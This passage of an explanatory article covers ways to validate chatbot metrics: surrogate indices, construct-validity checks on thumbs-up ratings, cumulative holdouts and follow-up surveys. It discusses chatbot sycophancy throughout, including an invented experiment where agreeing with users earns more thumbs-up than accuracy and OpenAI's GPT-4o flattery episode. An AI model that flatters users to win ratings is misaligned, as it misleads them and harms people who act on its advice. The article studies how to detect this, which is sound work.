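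The last two assumptions fail when the product raises the metric in a new way. Suppose the next version sends a reminder every day, which adds one active day and no finished tasks. The index rises by 5 points, twice as much as for the useful version. Among past users, an active day meant that someone had thought of a reason to open the chatbot, but now it may mean only that their phone buzzed. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar example from a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. If activity on day 7 has always predicted activity on day 60, a team can break the connection by sending a notification every seven days.

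Past data can also mislead without any such trick. People with a lot of free time are active in the first week and still active months later, even if the early activity doesn't cause the later activity. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that an index that ignores such shared causes will overestimate long-term effects. In a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, methods that relied on observational data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

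The index can work well when conditions are stable. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index with actual revenue over 18 months. From the second month on, the researchers could not distinguish the two estimates of the treatment's effect. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) tests an index on a Californian job programme with nine years of data. The estimate came closer to the true effect when it used more measures and more years of early results, but even the shorter version used four years.

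The workshop's participants preferred to learn the formula from past experiments instead of past users, which avoids the problem of free time. The analyst compares how much each experiment changed the early metric with how much it changed the late one. But if one group happens to contain keener users, its early and late activity will both look higher, and the two metrics will seem connected even across experiments that had no effect. One remedy is to split each experiment's participants at random and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. Learning from experiments also requires at least as many long experiments as there are metrics in the index, and most companies have few.

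The workshop's participants agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, and that published cases exaggerate how often this happens because reversals are more interesting. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the same metric.

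This is good evidence about business outcomes such as daily users, which the platforms wanted to predict. It doesn't show that daily users are a good measure of wellbeing, whether counted early or late. Reversals were the exception, but they were more common for changes to the quality of content, for games that extract more money from players, and for some pricing experiments. In the first two cases, a company can gain for a while from something its users dislike.

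A chatbot company could use the same method for wellbeing, with users' loneliness scores after six months as the late outcome. It would have to survey thousands of users twice to fit the index, then run at least one six-month experiment to check it.

### Five checks on a thumbs-up

Psychologists and political scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts their methods to computer systems and describes seven aspects of construct validity. The table applies five of them to the thumbs-up as a measure of how much a chatbot's answer helped.

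| Check | Question | What a team could do |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the metric cover the whole concept? | List what "helped" includes. A thumbs-up covers the user's opinion at the time, but not whether the advice worked or whom else it affected |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same concept? | Compare thumbs-up on health answers with doctors' grades |
| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something else? | Compare ratings of equally accurate answers that differ in flattery, tone or length |
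| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that aren't part of it? | See whether users who gave a thumbs-up to help with a tax form filed it without errors |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the metric? | Train a test version on it and see how the answers change |

The discriminant check is especially useful for detecting sycophancy. Suppose a team pays people to ask a chatbot factual questions and state their own opinion, which is right half the time. The team randomizes whether the chatbot's answer is correct and records how many answers get a thumbs-up.

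| | Answer agrees with the user | Answer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12% | 6% |
| Incorrect | 9% | 2% |

In this invented result, being correct adds 3.5 percentage points on average to the thumbs-up rate, and agreeing with the user adds 6.5. A simple comparison would show that correct answers get more thumbs-ups, so the rating contains some information about accuracy, but a model trained on it would gain more by learning to agree.

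The convergent check, which tests whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, is the easiest to pass for the wrong reason. Jacobs and Wallach caution that agreement between two measures with the same fault gives a false sense of security. If flattery raises both thumbs-up ratings and return visits, the correlation between them is no evidence that either one measures how much the product helps users.

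Their example from American health care shows how several checks can expose such a fault. Many programmes used predicted costs to find the patients who most needed extra care. Comparing these predictions with another measure based on costs would probably have revealed no problem. But only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black, which was surprisingly low given the poorer average health of Black Americans. Black patients were also sicker on average than white patients with the same predicted costs, because they had less access to care and so cost less when equally ill.

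A metric should also be *reliable*, meaning it gives similar results when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced teacher in New York whose official effectiveness score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year. A team can check reliability by comparing the share of thumbs-up ratings in two periods when the chatbot and its users stayed the same.

The thumbs-up probably does badly on the discriminant check for personal advice, as the experiments on flattery suggest. It may do much better for programming, where users can run the code before they rate it. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, so a team could reasonably trust the same button for one kind of conversation and ignore it for another.

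Content checks apply to human testers as well. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, notes that OpenAI's testers were told to focus on tone and style but were not explicitly told to look for sycophancy. Automated graders need the same scrutiny, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine language models as judges. If a team validates the thumbs-up against an AI grader that also prefers agreeable answers, both measures will have the same bias.

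### Small losses and long-run holdouts

A good metric can still miss harm that builds up over several launches. Suppose a team tests three changes in a quarter. Each gets more thumbs-up but lowers a guardrail metric, the share of users who finish their tasks, by 0.3%. An A/B test can measure the guardrail only to within 0.5%, so a typical result is a range from −0.8% to +0.2%. Because the range includes zero, the team reports no significant change and launches. After three launches, the loss is 0.9%.

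Buscher, who has worked on metrics at Bing and Facebook, describes the same trap in *Running IR Experiments with Real Users*, with clicks as the target and daily use as the guardrail. He suggests a cumulative holdout, a group of users who get none of the launches, so that the team can measure all the losses at once.

| Comparison | True change | Typical result | Chance of detecting the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
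| One launch against the version before it | −0.3% | −0.8% to +0.2% | 22% |
| All three launches against a holdout of the same size | −0.9% | −1.4% to −0.4% | 94% |
| All three launches against a holdout a tenth of that size | −0.9% | −2.0% to +0.2% | 35% |

The last row shows why a very small holdout isn't enough. Companies have a reason to keep holdouts small, because everyone in them misses out on improvements. A team can also tighten the guardrail rule for single launches. It could require the bottom of the range to be above −0.4%, instead of accepting any result whose range includes zero. A launch with a range from −0.8% to +0.2% would then have to wait for more data.

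Running a holdout for longer can also correct a first impression. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that sent people only the most relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. They add that what a long holdout measures often shifts, because the team keeps changing the product. It shows whether the changes did harm overall, but the team needs separate experiments to find out which one was responsible. A holdout also shows only what the team measures, so ten years of data on daily use won't reveal whether people are lonelier unless the team asks people in both groups how they are.

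### Making the product worse on purpose

Most changes have small effects, which makes it hard to see which way a metric responds. A team can get a clearer answer by choosing a change it is confident will make the product worse, showing it to a small random group of users and recording how every metric responds. Any metric that improves has the wrong sign for that kind of harm.

Microsoft did this with Bing. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) examines users who were deliberately given less relevant results. Sigerson and colleagues quote the finding that people at first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. An experiment that stopped after the first stage would have shown an increase in activity. The Bing bug had accidentally caused the same increase, but the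 planned experiment also let researchers see what happened next.

The method tests only the harms that the team thought of. A chatbot company could give some users an older model, or answers that take three messages instead of one. It would learn how its metrics respond to lower accuracy and to padding, but not how they respond to flattery. Giving users a flattering version is harder to justify. Some would act on its advice and never learn that they had been in an experiment, and the advice could also harm other people, such as a sister or a colleague. It would be better to test flattery on paid volunteers and tell them the purpose afterwards, or to study old logs from versions that turned out to be flattering.

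### Follow-up surveys and subgroups

A follow-up survey has to cover everyone the team assigned to each version, including those who have stopped using the product. Suppose a team assigns 1,000 people to a candid chatbot and 1,000 to a flattering one, and a month later asks them whether the advice served them well.

| | Replied | Said yes | Yes, as a share of replies | Yes, as a share of everyone assigned |
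|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 700 | 560 | 80% | 56% |
| Flattering | 600 | 510 | 85% | 51% |

The flattering version wins among those who replied, but the candid version wins if everyone who didn't reply would have said no. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so the team can't name a winner until it has reached more of the people who didn't reply, for example by offering to pay a random sample of them. Sigerson and colleagues point to a related bias at the start of an experiment. A short test mostly includes the most active users, because people who rarely open the product may not open it during the test.

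A team has to know which traits to record in order to find harm that an average hides. OpenAI reports that, in its joint research with MIT, people with a stronger tendency towards attachment, and those who saw the chatbot as a potential friend, were more likely to experience negative effects. These are correlations, but they can help a team choose what to ask about before an experiment begins.

Subgroup results are less precise than the overall result because each group contains fewer people. If 5% of users are strongly inclined to attachment, the team needs about twenty times as many participants to measure the effect on them as precisely as the average effect. Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. The team should therefore choose a few groups in advance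 and repeat the experiment before acting on a surprising result in any other group.

### What AI companies have disclosed

Most published examples of these methods come from search engines, social platforms and streaming services. Sigerson and colleagues use a change to a ranking algorithm as their standard case and say only that a similar problem may exist for chatbots.

OpenAI has disclosed more than most companies about how it tests its chatbot, including its A/B tests, use of thumbs ratings and research with MIT. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published after the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It hasn't published evidence that its measure of long-term satisfaction tracks how users fare. Resoneo, which monitors ChatGPT's website, finds that the page's code lists current experiments and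 features under test. The list shows that OpenAI runs many experiments, but not which metrics OpenAI uses to judge them or whether any users are in a long-run holdout.

In its study of risky conversations with Claude, Anthropic compared thumbs ratings with signs of distorted beliefs, which is a partial discriminant check. Meta has published a predictive check on its heart metric, but the outcome was whether new users stayed active. Microsoft built its collection of labelled experiments for Bing and has not said publicly whether it keeps one for Copilot.

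None of the four has published a labelled collection of chatbot experiments, an anchor-variable model for chatbot answers, or results from a long-run holdout that measured users' wellbeing. They may well use some of these methods privately. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would be a good first entry for a labelled collection at OpenAI.
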